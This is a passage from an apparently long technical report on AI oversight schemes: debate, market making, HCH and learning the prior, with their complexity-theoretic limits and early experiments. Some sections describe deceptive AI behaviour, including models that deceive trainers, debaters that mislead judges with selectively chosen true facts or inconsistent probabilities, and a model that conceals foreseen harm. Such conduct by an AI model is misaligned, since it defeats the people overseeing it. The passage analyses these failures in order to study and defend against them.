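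Developers could instead run each question until the forecast stops moving and discard the ones that take too long. Hubinger said he had this in mind. But they would then train M only on questions that settle fairly quickly, and would have to hope that it could extend the pattern to slower ones. Suppose every training question settles within 20 rounds. A model that predicts Hugh's settled view and a model that predicts his view after 50 rounds would give the same answers throughout training. They would differ only on questions like the one about democracy, where nobody could check their answers.

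The commenter asked which of these two models training would produce. Hubinger said this depended on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows. He guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a model that tried to deceive people. If it didn't, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the intended goal. If it really was trying to report Hugh's view after some number of rounds, he thought it would probably have no fixed cut-off, since a rule without one is simpler.

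The commenter worried about decisions that people can't postpone, such as whether to support a new system of government based on AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that demands most of their resources. Hubinger agreed that this concern deserved serious attention. He presented market making as a good target for training but didn't claim to have solved the problem of how a model generalises from what it has learned.

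### What researchers have tried

The 2018 puzzle experiments by Christiano and colleagues are the most direct evidence that training can build up from easy questions to hard ones. Shah pointed out that requiring each subquestion to be smaller than the original question is reasonable for simple algorithmic problems like these. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a person split a question in a way that led back to it.

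Market making has had much less testing. Cameron Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small working version for a course on AI alignment in 2024. He showed that open-weight language models could play the predictor and the adversary. He hadn't yet written the steps that train the models on their rewards, so the project couldn't show whether training would converge. He also didn't claim to have measured how well the scheme works.

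In November 2025, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues) reported a larger experiment in which the same language model played both predictor and trader. The predictor read a question, such as whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes, and gave a claim, its reasons and a probability. The trader was told not to make anything up and wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible. The predictor then saw the trader's earlier arguments and answered again.

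A run ended after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose test of whether the forecast has settled. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 would pass, even though they cross 0.5 and are still rising.

Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers and compared each model's last judgement with its first. The table gives the average gain in accuracy for each family of models.

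| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2.7% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | 1.2% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Basic moral intuitions (ETHICS Commonsense) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Fairness (ETHICS Justice) | −0.3% | 10.0% | −0.9% |

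The paper gives −1.00% for the GPT models on fairness, but the five results it lists average −0.3%, so this report uses −0.3%. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Some averages depend heavily on one model. For example, Llama 70B gained 17% on common misconceptions, while the three smaller Llama models gained about 1% on average.

Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen3 results partly fit this pattern, but the GPT results don't, since the model that gained most was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-4.1 models. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't explain how the debates worked or give the debate results for each model.

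These results give some support to the hope that arguments chosen for their effect lead towards the truth more often than away from it. The support is limited because Gho and colleagues instructed the trader not to invent anything and left deceptive traders for later work. The experiment also had no comparison in which the model reconsidered its answer several times without a trader, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thinking.

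The set-up differs from Hubinger's in more basic ways. No human judge took part, so the predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. Neither role was trained, so the experiment couldn't test whether the process converges. Neither project has therefore tested the coin-flip objection. The measure of success is different too. Hubinger wants a predictor whose first forecast already takes the later arguments into account, so that people can use it without the adversary. If training achieved that, the gap between the first judgement and the last, which Gho and colleagues count as the benefit of market making, would almost disappear.

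## How hard a question each scheme can answer in principle

If training did reach the limit of each scheme, the resulting models could answer questions far beyond Hugh's own abilities, though some schemes could handle harder questions than others. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Irving and colleagues used this classification to estimate how hard a question debate could answer, and Hubinger extended the comparison to HCH, market making and other proposals.

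### Adding eight numbers

Hugh has to find the total of 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4, 2 and 6. He can look up any number on the list, but he can add only two numbers at a time. The right answer is 38.

Suppose two debaters are asked for the total of a list, and Bob answers 38 while Alice answers 40. Alice has to support her answer by splitting the list in half and giving a total for each half. Bob then disputes one of the two totals, and Alice has to support it by splitting that half in the same way.

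| Alice's claim | Her totals for the two halves | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list adds up to 40 | 17 and 23 | 23 |
| 9, 4, 2 and 6 add up to 23 | 13 and 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 6 add up to 10 | 2 and 8 | 8 |

Hugh looks up the last number, finds a 6 and declares Bob the winner. He has followed three disputes, checked one addition in each and looked up one number. If Alice had answered 38 and given true totals throughout, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute.

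In plain market making, Hugh has to reach the total himself from the arguments he reads. If each argument can add only two numbers, he needs four additions to get 11, 6, 13 and 8, two more to get 17 and 21, and a seventh to get 38. He can't skip the early additions, because he has no reason to trust Adv's total for half the list.

Shah generalised this to a list of N numbers, for which a debate grows in length with log N and a market-making transcript grows with N. A million numbers would take about 20 disputes in a debate, or 999,999 additions in market making. Shah concluded that market making was less competitive than debate, because it would answer fewer questions with transcripts of the same length and would cost more to train with transcripts long enough to answer as many.

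Hubinger replied that market making could catch up if Adv can cite M's answers to smaller questions. He argued, using sums as an example, that M would then have to be right about single numbers, and therefore about pairs, lists of four and finally all eight numbers. For the last step, Adv can simply cite M's answers of 17 and 21 for the two halves, and Hugh only has to add them. Once fully trained, M gives the total of 38 immediately.

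The other additions still have to be done. M needs correct answers to 15 questions (eight single numbers, four pairs, two lists of four and the whole list), and Hugh checks one small thing for each. He does all the checking in one transcript in plain market making, but over many training runs in Hubinger's version.

### Measuring difficulty

Let n be the length of a question, for instance in characters. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

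Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure that the debate's designers can choose. They assume that the two AI debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible. They then ask which complexity classes of problems the judge could get answered correctly.

| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those that a program can solve in polynomial time | Sorting a list |
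| NP | Those in which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Whether a large sudoku has a solution |
| PSPACE | Those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns |
| EXP | Those that a program can solve in exponential time | What a given program will output within 2ⁿ steps |
| NEXP | Those in which a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time | Whether a sudoku with 2ⁿ squares, described by a short rule, has a solution |
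| R | Those that some program always solves eventually, with no limit on time or memory | Any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle, given long enough |

Each class includes the ones above it. EXP is known to be larger than P. Most computer scientists believe that NP and PSPACE are too, but nobody has proved it.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger says that a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if Hugh has a strategy for every problem in the class. Each strategy must take polynomial time, counting each consultation of the model as one step, and ensure that any optimal model gives the right answer. Hugh needn't be able to check that answer, but he has to know that the model is optimal, and can then infer that its answer is right. The proofs give lower bounds, so a proposal may be able to answer harder questions than its place on the list suggests.

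Debate shows how adding an opponent extends Hugh's reach. If he answers questions alone, he can handle only problems in P. If a model can give him a proof to check, he can get answers to problems in NP. If Bob can reply to Alice's proof, Alice to Bob's reply, and so on, Alice's answer is right when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Alice can win if she has a statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob's reply x₂, she has a statement x₃, and so on, until Hugh decides in her favour. Any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns, so debate can in principle solve any such problem.

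Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes have at most 100 digits. There are more than 10⁹⁷ of them, so Hugh could never see a full list. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range, Bob disputes one half, and they continue as they did with the eight numbers. After at most 333 disputes, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which a program can check quickly.

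Hubinger's updated list includes the following results.

| Class | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|
| P | Training a model to imitate Hugh |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Weak HCH; market making in which Adv can cite M |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Strong HCH; market making with pointers |

Plain market making isn't on the list, but Shah compared it to NP, since Adv has to give Hugh a complete argument that he can check himself. Hubinger also puts two relatives of amplification at EXP. In both, Hugh scores a model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Hugh can score each answer by how close it is to the one he would have written, so the best-scoring model gives the same answers as weak HCH.

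Cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP because it forces a debater to commit to an answer too large to write down. Suppose Alice claims to have solved a sudoku with 2ⁿ squares. Bob can name two squares in the same row where her solution has the same number, and Hugh can ask a separate copy of Alice about each. Neither copy knows which square the other was asked about, so they can't change the solution to avoid the clash.

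### Naming one cell at a time

Hubinger's proofs use a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. At each step the machine follows a fixed set of rules to change the symbol under the head, move the head to a neighbouring cell, or both. It can run any program this way, though slowly.

In Hubinger's first proof about weak HCH, every message contained a Turing machine's whole tape. Each copy of the human worked out one step and passed the new tape to another copy, until the machine stopped. The chain of copies could be any length, but the tape had to fit into a message a person could read. The proof showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, which limits memory but not time.

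A program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps might use nearly 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, far too many for anyone to read. But a person can identify any one cell at any one time step with two numbers of at most 31 digits each. A commenter on Hubinger's post used this idea to sketch a proof that weak HCH accesses EXP, and Hubinger replied that he was already writing up a similar proof.

Take a machine with only two rules. If the head reads a 1, it moves one cell to the right. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and the machine stops.

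| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Position of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cell 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cell 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cell 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stopped |

Suppose Hugh has to say what cell 3 holds at step 3, and nobody has written out this table. He asks one copy what the cell held at step 2 and another whether the head was there. They answer "0" and "yes", so he applies the second rule and answers "1". The second copy finds the head by asking where it was at step 1 and what it read there. Each question leads only to questions about earlier steps, until the copies reach step 0 and can read the starting tape.

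The same method works for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The chain of copies is then 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, but each copy handles only a few short messages. To get the program's output, Hugh asks about a step late enough that the machine must have stopped. In market making, Adv cites M's answers to the same small questions, and Hugh ignores any argument that doesn't apply the machine's rules correctly.

Even the numbers that name a cell and a step can become too long to read if the program runs for long enough. Pointers remove this limit. The copies store the tape on each side of the head as a chain of items, each containing one symbol and a pointer to the next item. A copy needs only the machine's current state, the symbol under the head and two pointers. To move the head one cell to the right, the copy adds the old symbol to the left-hand chain and takes the next one from the right-hand chain. This takes the same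 small effort for any length of tape, so strong HCH can follow any program that eventually stops. Hubinger's proof for market making with pointers works backwards from the step at which the program stops, much as his proof about sums works up from single numbers.

Irving notes that in a version of debate that uses pointers, the judge still does only a polynomial amount of work. The debaters, however, have to do an unlimited amount. The stored text could also be too large for any real computer's memory, so R describes what pointers make possible in theory, and developers could not get close to it in practice.

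### How deep the tree can be

Irving has put amplification at PSPACE, the same complexity class as debate, while Hubinger lists weak HCH at EXP. Both can be right because they allow trees of different depths.

Suppose the tree has 100 levels and every Hugh above the bottom asks three questions. The tree then contains about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ Hughs. One person could still work through it one branch at a time, keeping notes only on the chain of questions that led to the current one. That chain never has more than 100 questions, so the work takes an enormous amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory, which keeps it within PSPACE.

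A tree of about 100 levels can follow a program for 2¹⁰⁰ steps if the whole tape fits in a message. Hugh asks one copy of himself for the tape at the halfway point, then gives that tape to another copy and asks for the tape at the end. Each copy splits its share in the same way, so the number of steps halves at every level. Only programs with tapes too long for a message need the cell-by-cell method, which goes back one step per level and therefore needs 2¹⁰⁰ levels.

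Iterated amplification adds one level to the tree in each round of training. A project that ran for 1,000 rounds would fall far short of 2¹⁰⁰ levels unless the model learned a pattern that held far beyond the depths it was trained on. PSPACE therefore seems the fairer comparison for amplification in practice, though even PSPACE overstates what it can answer.

### Do the classes apply to real systems?

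A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that these results might be bad news. If PSPACE is larger than P, nobody can build a machine that solves every PSPACE problem in a reasonable time. All of these schemes would solve such problems at equilibrium, so nobody can build a machine that behaves as the schemes would there. The arguments that the schemes are safe are about their equilibria, and therefore don't establish that any machine developers could build would be safe.

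One reply was that the classes are only an analogy. Taken literally, the assumptions that people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing else lead to the absurd result that no machine could do anything a person can't. People can solve very small cases of problems thought to lie outside P, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. The classes describe how effort grows as problems get larger, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Irving and colleagues also call their results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the analogy to suggest that the strength of the models and the training, rather than human feedback, could set the limit.

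The other reply was that knowing what happens at the optimum is useful even if no model gets there. People reasonably trust a training method more if it would reach the right answer with unlimited data and computing power. This is a good reason to reject a scheme with a bad optimum, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety. One participant in the discussion, who mostly accepted that objection, thought developers would need separate guarantees for models that fall short of equilibrium.

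Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. An AI system that invented a fast way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine would do something valuable that no person had managed, even though the problem was always in P. Much of what people want from AI systems may be of this kind, and a scheme's complexity class doesn't show whether the scheme would help with it.

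The proofs also differ in how closely they resemble a scheme's intended use. In the debate proof, two opponents narrow a large disagreement down to a small one, which is what debaters should do when they argue about a hospital file or a bridge. In the proofs for HCH and market making, Hugh behaves like one component of a computer and ignores everything except a few permitted messages. One participant found those proofs less convincing for this reason. They show that the structure could carry out a huge computation, but not how Hugh could turn the question about the bridge into one. So market making's higher place on the list is little reason to expect better advice from it than from debate.

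A higher complexity class does not protect against a systematic bias in Hugh's judgement. As Irving notes, debate and amplification only speed up a much larger process, which would share the bias.

### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 analysis of debate, an honest debater might need exponential computation. For example, the debater would have to know how many primes have at most 100 digits before defending the right total, and no real system could count them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

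Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of human judgement. If the search found 400 studies, people might have to make 400 such judgements to check the review. The debate works as follows:

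1. Alice carries out the review and writes down every step, including her predictions of what people would say about each study.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. People judge that step and nothing else.

If a task takes T steps, an honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than that, in proportion to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When people's judgements are consistent, the number of judgements needed stays constant however large T becomes.

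The protocol changes when people disagree. Alice might predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure. Tiny errors in many predictions could still add up to a wrong conclusion, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use a number K to measure how sensitive the result is. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points.

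The number of human judgements grows with K², so for a task with 10,000 steps, the method saves effort only if K is well below 100. Even when K is 1 and the number of judgements is constant, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, because it estimates the raters' level of agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point. Developers could presumably accept a rougher estimate.

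A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. One example is a calculation made up of simple yes-or-no operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. If there are about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to find out which one Bob means and three more for its result and its two inputs, which is enough to settle the debate. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. That number doesn't measure how hard it is to judge.

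The 2023 protocols apply only to arguments that people could check in full themselves, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, consider the objection that an AI system may reason in steps people can't judge. They answer that, on a widely held view of computation, people could reproduce anything the system does with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can be enormous. If the system takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, Alice has to write out a trillion steps. Letting her skip the intermediate steps allows obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the faulty step with reasonable effort. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, judges all current debate protocols insufficient in at least some way, including this one.

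### Human judgement as a black box

By the theorem IP = PSPACE, one untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE without an opponent, so debate may seem unnecessary. IP stands for "interactive proof", an exchange in which the judge questions a more powerful system.

The proof turns the problem into equations and tests them at random numbers. This requires a full mathematical description of the problem, which nobody can write for human judgement. Suppose 1 means that a contract contains a penalty clause and 0 means that it doesn't. Hugh can judge both versions, but the test might need his judgement at 17, which doesn't correspond to any contract.

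A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult a black box that answers questions without showing how it works. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the result for debate does, because Alice and Bob can still take turns and Hugh can still judge the last statement. Cross-examination and pointers also keep their power when the debaters compete. In June 2025, UK AISI's alignment team proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Passing this test doesn't by itself make a scheme useful, since a result can relativise even if the black box gives bad advice.

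Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept the need to relativise but look for methods that don't need an opponent. They think it may be unrealistic to assume that two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can work for every computation that uses a black box. For example, if the result depends on each of 10,000 judgements being right, the judge may have to check them all.

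A single system can be enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 judgements and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. A dishonest system would then have to falsify more than 100 judgements to change the result, and a random check of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The full method is more complicated, because one judgement may determine which question comes next. Chen and colleagues also give a method for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure, which could include databases converted into a suitable form.

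One proposal is to make human judgements more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This works against occasional mistakes, but it would help much less in HCH, where everyone Hugh could ask is a copy of himself with the same biases. The result may also depend on a single value judgement, such as whether a shorter drive is worth a noisier riverbank, and spot-checking the other judgements would not settle it.

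### The cost of reaching agreement

Complexity theory can also measure how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies participants who start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates are close on every objective they care about. The participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The paper gives a method that always lets them reach agreement, but the number of messages grows with the number of possible situations in a task. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ situations.

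Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a revised version for the AAAI conference, also proves a lower bound that applies to every possible method. With k objectives, N participants and a permitted gap of ε between their estimates, the number of bits they exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

k × N² × log(1/ε).

This is small for one objective and two participants, but fifty objectives and 1,000 participants multiply it by 12.5 million. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people will have to agree on a short list of priorities.

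This barrier matters less for HCH than it may appear, because HCH idealises one person's judgement. If the town wanted an answer that all its residents would accept, it would have to bring them to agreement, whereas HCH avoids this by choosing Hugh. A debate can end with the loser still disagreeing, as long as Hugh can pick the winner, although Nayebi treats debate as a special case in which the two debaters have to agree exactly. The bound also concerns agreement rather than accuracy, so Hugh and Alice could quickly agree that the eight numbers add up to 40 even if that total is wrong.

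## Thinking longer and knowing more

All of these schemes aim at what a person would conclude after seeing everything relevant. To reach that conclusion, the person may need to think harder about the information they already have or learn new facts, and the schemes differ in how well they help with each.

Suppose an old mine tunnel runs under the east bank of the river, and the only record of it is a map in a retired engineer's attic. HCH won't find the tunnel, whether it uses 121 Hughs or a billion, because each copy knows only what Hugh knows, what the question contains and what he can look up. The copies might realise they should ask about mining, and HCH could then advise the council to advertise for old maps. In market making or debate, an AI system that had learned about the tunnel elsewhere could mention it, and a trader in market HCH could try to convey it through prices. But Hugh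 would then have to decide whether to believe a claim he can't check, made by a source that is rewarded for changing his mind or for winning.

### A sample that wasn't random

In Shah's example of the 100 numbers, Adv uses true facts to mislead the judge. Adv claims to have drawn a 20 and a 30 at random, which suggests a total of about 2,500 instead of the true 1,000 or so. Both numbers are on the list and the multiplication is right, but Adv lied about choosing them at random. A rule that debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal wouldn't stop this argument, because Adv hasn't faked any.

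In HCH, nobody is trying to mislead Hugh. He can divide the list among his copies, or choose some positions himself and ask which numbers are at those positions. But if he can't access the list, his copies can only guess.

Plain market making relies on a later argument to correct a misleading one. Adv could earn a reward by showing Hugh some smaller numbers, but Hugh has no more reason to trust the second sample than the first. He would have to see the whole list or insist on choosing which positions to see. Letting Adv cite M's totals for the two halves of the list helps only if those totals are right and Hugh knows to prefer them to a sample.

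Debate lets Hugh settle the matter without trusting anyone's sample. If Alice claims 2,500, Bob can narrow the disagreement as he did with the eight numbers, and after about seven disputes Hugh has only one number to look up. Bob could also question a saved copy of Alice about how she drew the numbers.

None of this helps much when Hugh can't go back to the source. Suppose Alice says that engineers drilled two holes at randomly chosen spots in the east bank last spring and found firm ground near the surface. Hugh can't drill again during the debate. Bob can look for a record that contradicts her, but if there isn't one, Hugh should treat the two holes as weak evidence.

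### Learning the prior

Some of the facts Hugh lacks are in data that would take him thousands of years to read. A neural network trained on the data can pick up many of them, but Hugh then has to judge answers based on knowledge he doesn't have. In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to give him that knowledge. A prior is what someone expects before seeing the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, calls it imitative generalisation.

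Barnes's example is a collection of labelled dog photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on them might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail on photos of huskies on grass. People would find that rule odd even if they had never seen a husky. Their prior is better than the network's, but they can't study millions of photos. The proposal combines the two:

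1. Developers search for a text, Z, that people find plausible and that helps them label the old photos correctly.
2. People use the best Z to label a random sample of the new photos.
3. A model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of the new photos.

People decide how the lessons from the old photos apply to the new ones, and the model only has to imitate their judgements on photos from the same collection.

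To compare candidate texts, let D be the old photos with their labels. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition of Christiano's idea, derives the objective from Bayes' theorem:

P(Z | D) = P(Z) × P(D | Z) ÷ P(D).

P(D) is the same for every Z, so the best Z is the one with the largest value of

P(Z) × P(D | Z).

Here P(Z) is how probable Hugh finds Z before seeing the data, and P(D | Z) is the probability he would give to all the correct labels if he took Z to be true. If the photos are independent once Z is given, one can take logarithms and maximise

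log P(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over all the photos,

where x is a photo and y is its label. Hugh therefore never has to consider more than one photo at a time. He makes some of these judgements himself, and a model trained on them estimates the rest.

The table compares two texts on 20 photos, using invented probabilities.

| Z | P(Z) | Probability of each correct label | P(D given Z) | Product |
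|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.0243 |
| If the lower half of the photo is white, the dog is a husky | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.0004 |

The snow rule fits the old photos better, because snow is easier to recognise than a wolf-like build. The description of the dog still scores about 68 times higher overall, because Hugh finds it much more plausible.

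Enough data would still outweigh his prior. Each extra photo improves the snow rule's relative score by about 5.6%, so it would overtake the description at 98 photos. If the rule gave the label "husky" a probability of 0.05 for a photo taken on grass, a single husky on grass would cut that relative score by a factor of 18. A better Z might describe the dog and add that the huskies in this collection were all in snowy places. Hugh could then use the snow to label the old photos without relying on it for the new ones.

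Z can also include uncertainty. One of Christiano's examples is a statement that a disease's reproduction number (how many people each patient infects) is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3.

Even with a good Z, the final model could fail in rare cases. One commenter imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then has to answer 10N questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only ensures good answers on average and that rare failures need a separate solution.

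### When Z is too large to read

A page about dogs is short enough for Hugh to read, but the background knowledge Z that he needs to assess a new drug could fill a library. Christiano suggested using amplification or debate when Z is too long to read. In debate, two AI systems could argue about what to predict if everything in Z is true, quoting only the relevant passages. In HCH, Hugh could give his copies a pointer to Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to letting someone use Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question.

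Z would give HCH or debate many of the facts they would otherwise lack, provided those facts are in the data. Barnes pointed out that without Z, people would have to go back through the whole dataset whenever a question depended on it. If that took too long, they would have to ignore the model's answer or hope it was right.

But Hugh makes his predictions as though Z were true, so somebody has to judge whether Z is plausible. Irving argues in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) that this may be very hard when Z is large.

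The obvious way to define P(Z) is as the probability that every statement in Z is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements and Hugh gives each one a probability of 99%. If the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they are 1,000 ways of saying the same thing, the probability is about 0.99. Hugh can't judge Z as a whole without knowing how its statements are related.

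Irving gives the example of four differently worded statements that a husky is a large, fluffy dog similar to a wolf, plus the statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four husky statements are true is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to about 0.81. Hugh could account for these relationships by sorting the statements into groups, but Z would probably be a neural network that produces statements on request. Such a network may be able to produce a long series of statements from huskies to tomatoes, each closely related to the next, with no natural place to divide them into groups.

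People usually cope with complicated subjects by considering a few statements at a time. Irving hoped that one could similarly calculate P(Z) from the probabilities of small sets of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this isn't always possible. The table gives an example of this kind.

| Three statements about one roll | Probability of each | Probability that any given two are true | Probability that all three are true |
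|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Someone who looked at only two statements at a time couldn't tell these cases apart. A dishonest debater could use the probabilities of the pairs as evidence that all three statements might be true together when they can't be. Similar examples exist for larger sets, so letting Hugh consider ten statements at a time wouldn't remove the problem.

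Shah thought an ordinary debate might be enough. If Alice and Bob disagree about P(Z), they can split Z in half, find which half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. Irving replied that this seemed to assume that one can calculate P(Z) from the probabilities of pairs of statements. Shah granted that the debaters would end up arguing about how probable one sentence is given everything else in Z, which Hugh couldn't judge straight away. But he thought they could debate that too, quoting from Z as they would from any large document. If this didn't work here, he said, it was unclear why it would work for other questions. Irving didn't accept this, because a method can work for some questions and fail for others. Neither knew what a debate about P(Z) that Hugh could follow would look like.

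Irving also describes a way to lie about probabilities without looking wrong in any single debate. Suppose there are 1,000 possible causes of a fall in traffic, and only one can be right. The model gives a probability of 5% to whichever cause is being debated. Each figure seems modest, but they add up to 5,000%. To detect this, someone has to sample many causes and estimate the total, which debate doesn't normally require.

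A model could be inconsistent about economic policy in the same way, recommending government stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another. Irving borrows this example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who claims that stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. Hubinger suggests letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said about a different question before it saw the present one. This would make debate more like market making, where Adv can cite M's other forecasts. He thinks M can itself be seen as a kind of Z, which market making pushes towards consistency. But if an inconsistency is spread over so many answers that nobody can show it to Hugh in a short argument, market making can't correct it either.

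Irving didn't think the method had to be perfect. Computers round off numbers in long calculations, but if a calculation is well designed, even a very intelligent adversary can't find inputs that make the rounding errors exceed a known limit. He hoped for a similar safety margin here, but researchers would first have to understand how the estimates of P(Z) go wrong.

### From a library to a neural network

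Christiano originally imagined Z as something much larger than a neural network, which another network would store in compressed form. About a year later, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he wrote that he had moved away from this view and now thought Z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network developers would get by training on the data in the ordinary way. That network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, already summarise what it got from the data. Developers would prefer Z only if it were about as useful as those weights. Irving also thought Z would probably end up being the weights.

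Hugh can't read a list of weights, so he would need explanations of what the parts of the network do. Barnes suggested searching for a network and its explanations together. The explanations might be that one part detects ears and another detects huskies. If Hugh saw that the supposed husky detector responded to snow without any ears or fur, he would give that combination of network and explanations a low prior probability.

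This brings the proposal close to "microscope AI", in which researchers study a trained network to extract the knowledge it contains, then use that knowledge themselves without running the network. Whether Hugh could get missing facts this way depends on how well people can interpret neural networks. In a reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving suggested that if simplified probabilities weren't accurate enough, safety might require letting the model act only on knowledge that people could interpret.

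### What a person would say and what the model knows

Without something like Z, developers might ask the network directly what it knows. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) explains why training may not produce an honest answer. In its example, a model is given several days of video and trained with human-supplied answers to questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. If the model can predict that someone will blackmail Alice and that the labellers won't notice, an honest model would report the blackmail, but one that had learned to predict human answers would leave it out.

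Training could favour a model that predicts people's answers over one that answers honestly, for two reasons. The labels contain people's mistakes, so a model that predicts the mistakes fits the data better. Predicting people may also be simpler to learn. Both models need a detailed picture of the world, which already includes people and how they talk, but the honest model also needs rules for putting everything in that picture into words. Christiano illustrates this with invented sizes of 1,000 bits for the part that predicts people's answers and 10,000 bits for the part that answers honestly.

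As a remedy, Christiano proposes training both parts together and requiring them to agree on a set of carefully checked examples. Most of the ways the model might represent people would make the two parts disagree, so this requirement also provides a lot of information about people. In his calculation, this saves about 10,000 bits, enough to offset those needed to specify the honest part. To favour honesty, developers would then add examples in which people first gave a wrong answer and a more careful investigation corrected it. Christiano thought few of the details would hold up.

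A more careful investigation can't always find the truth. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* defines an idealised person's answer to a question q as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

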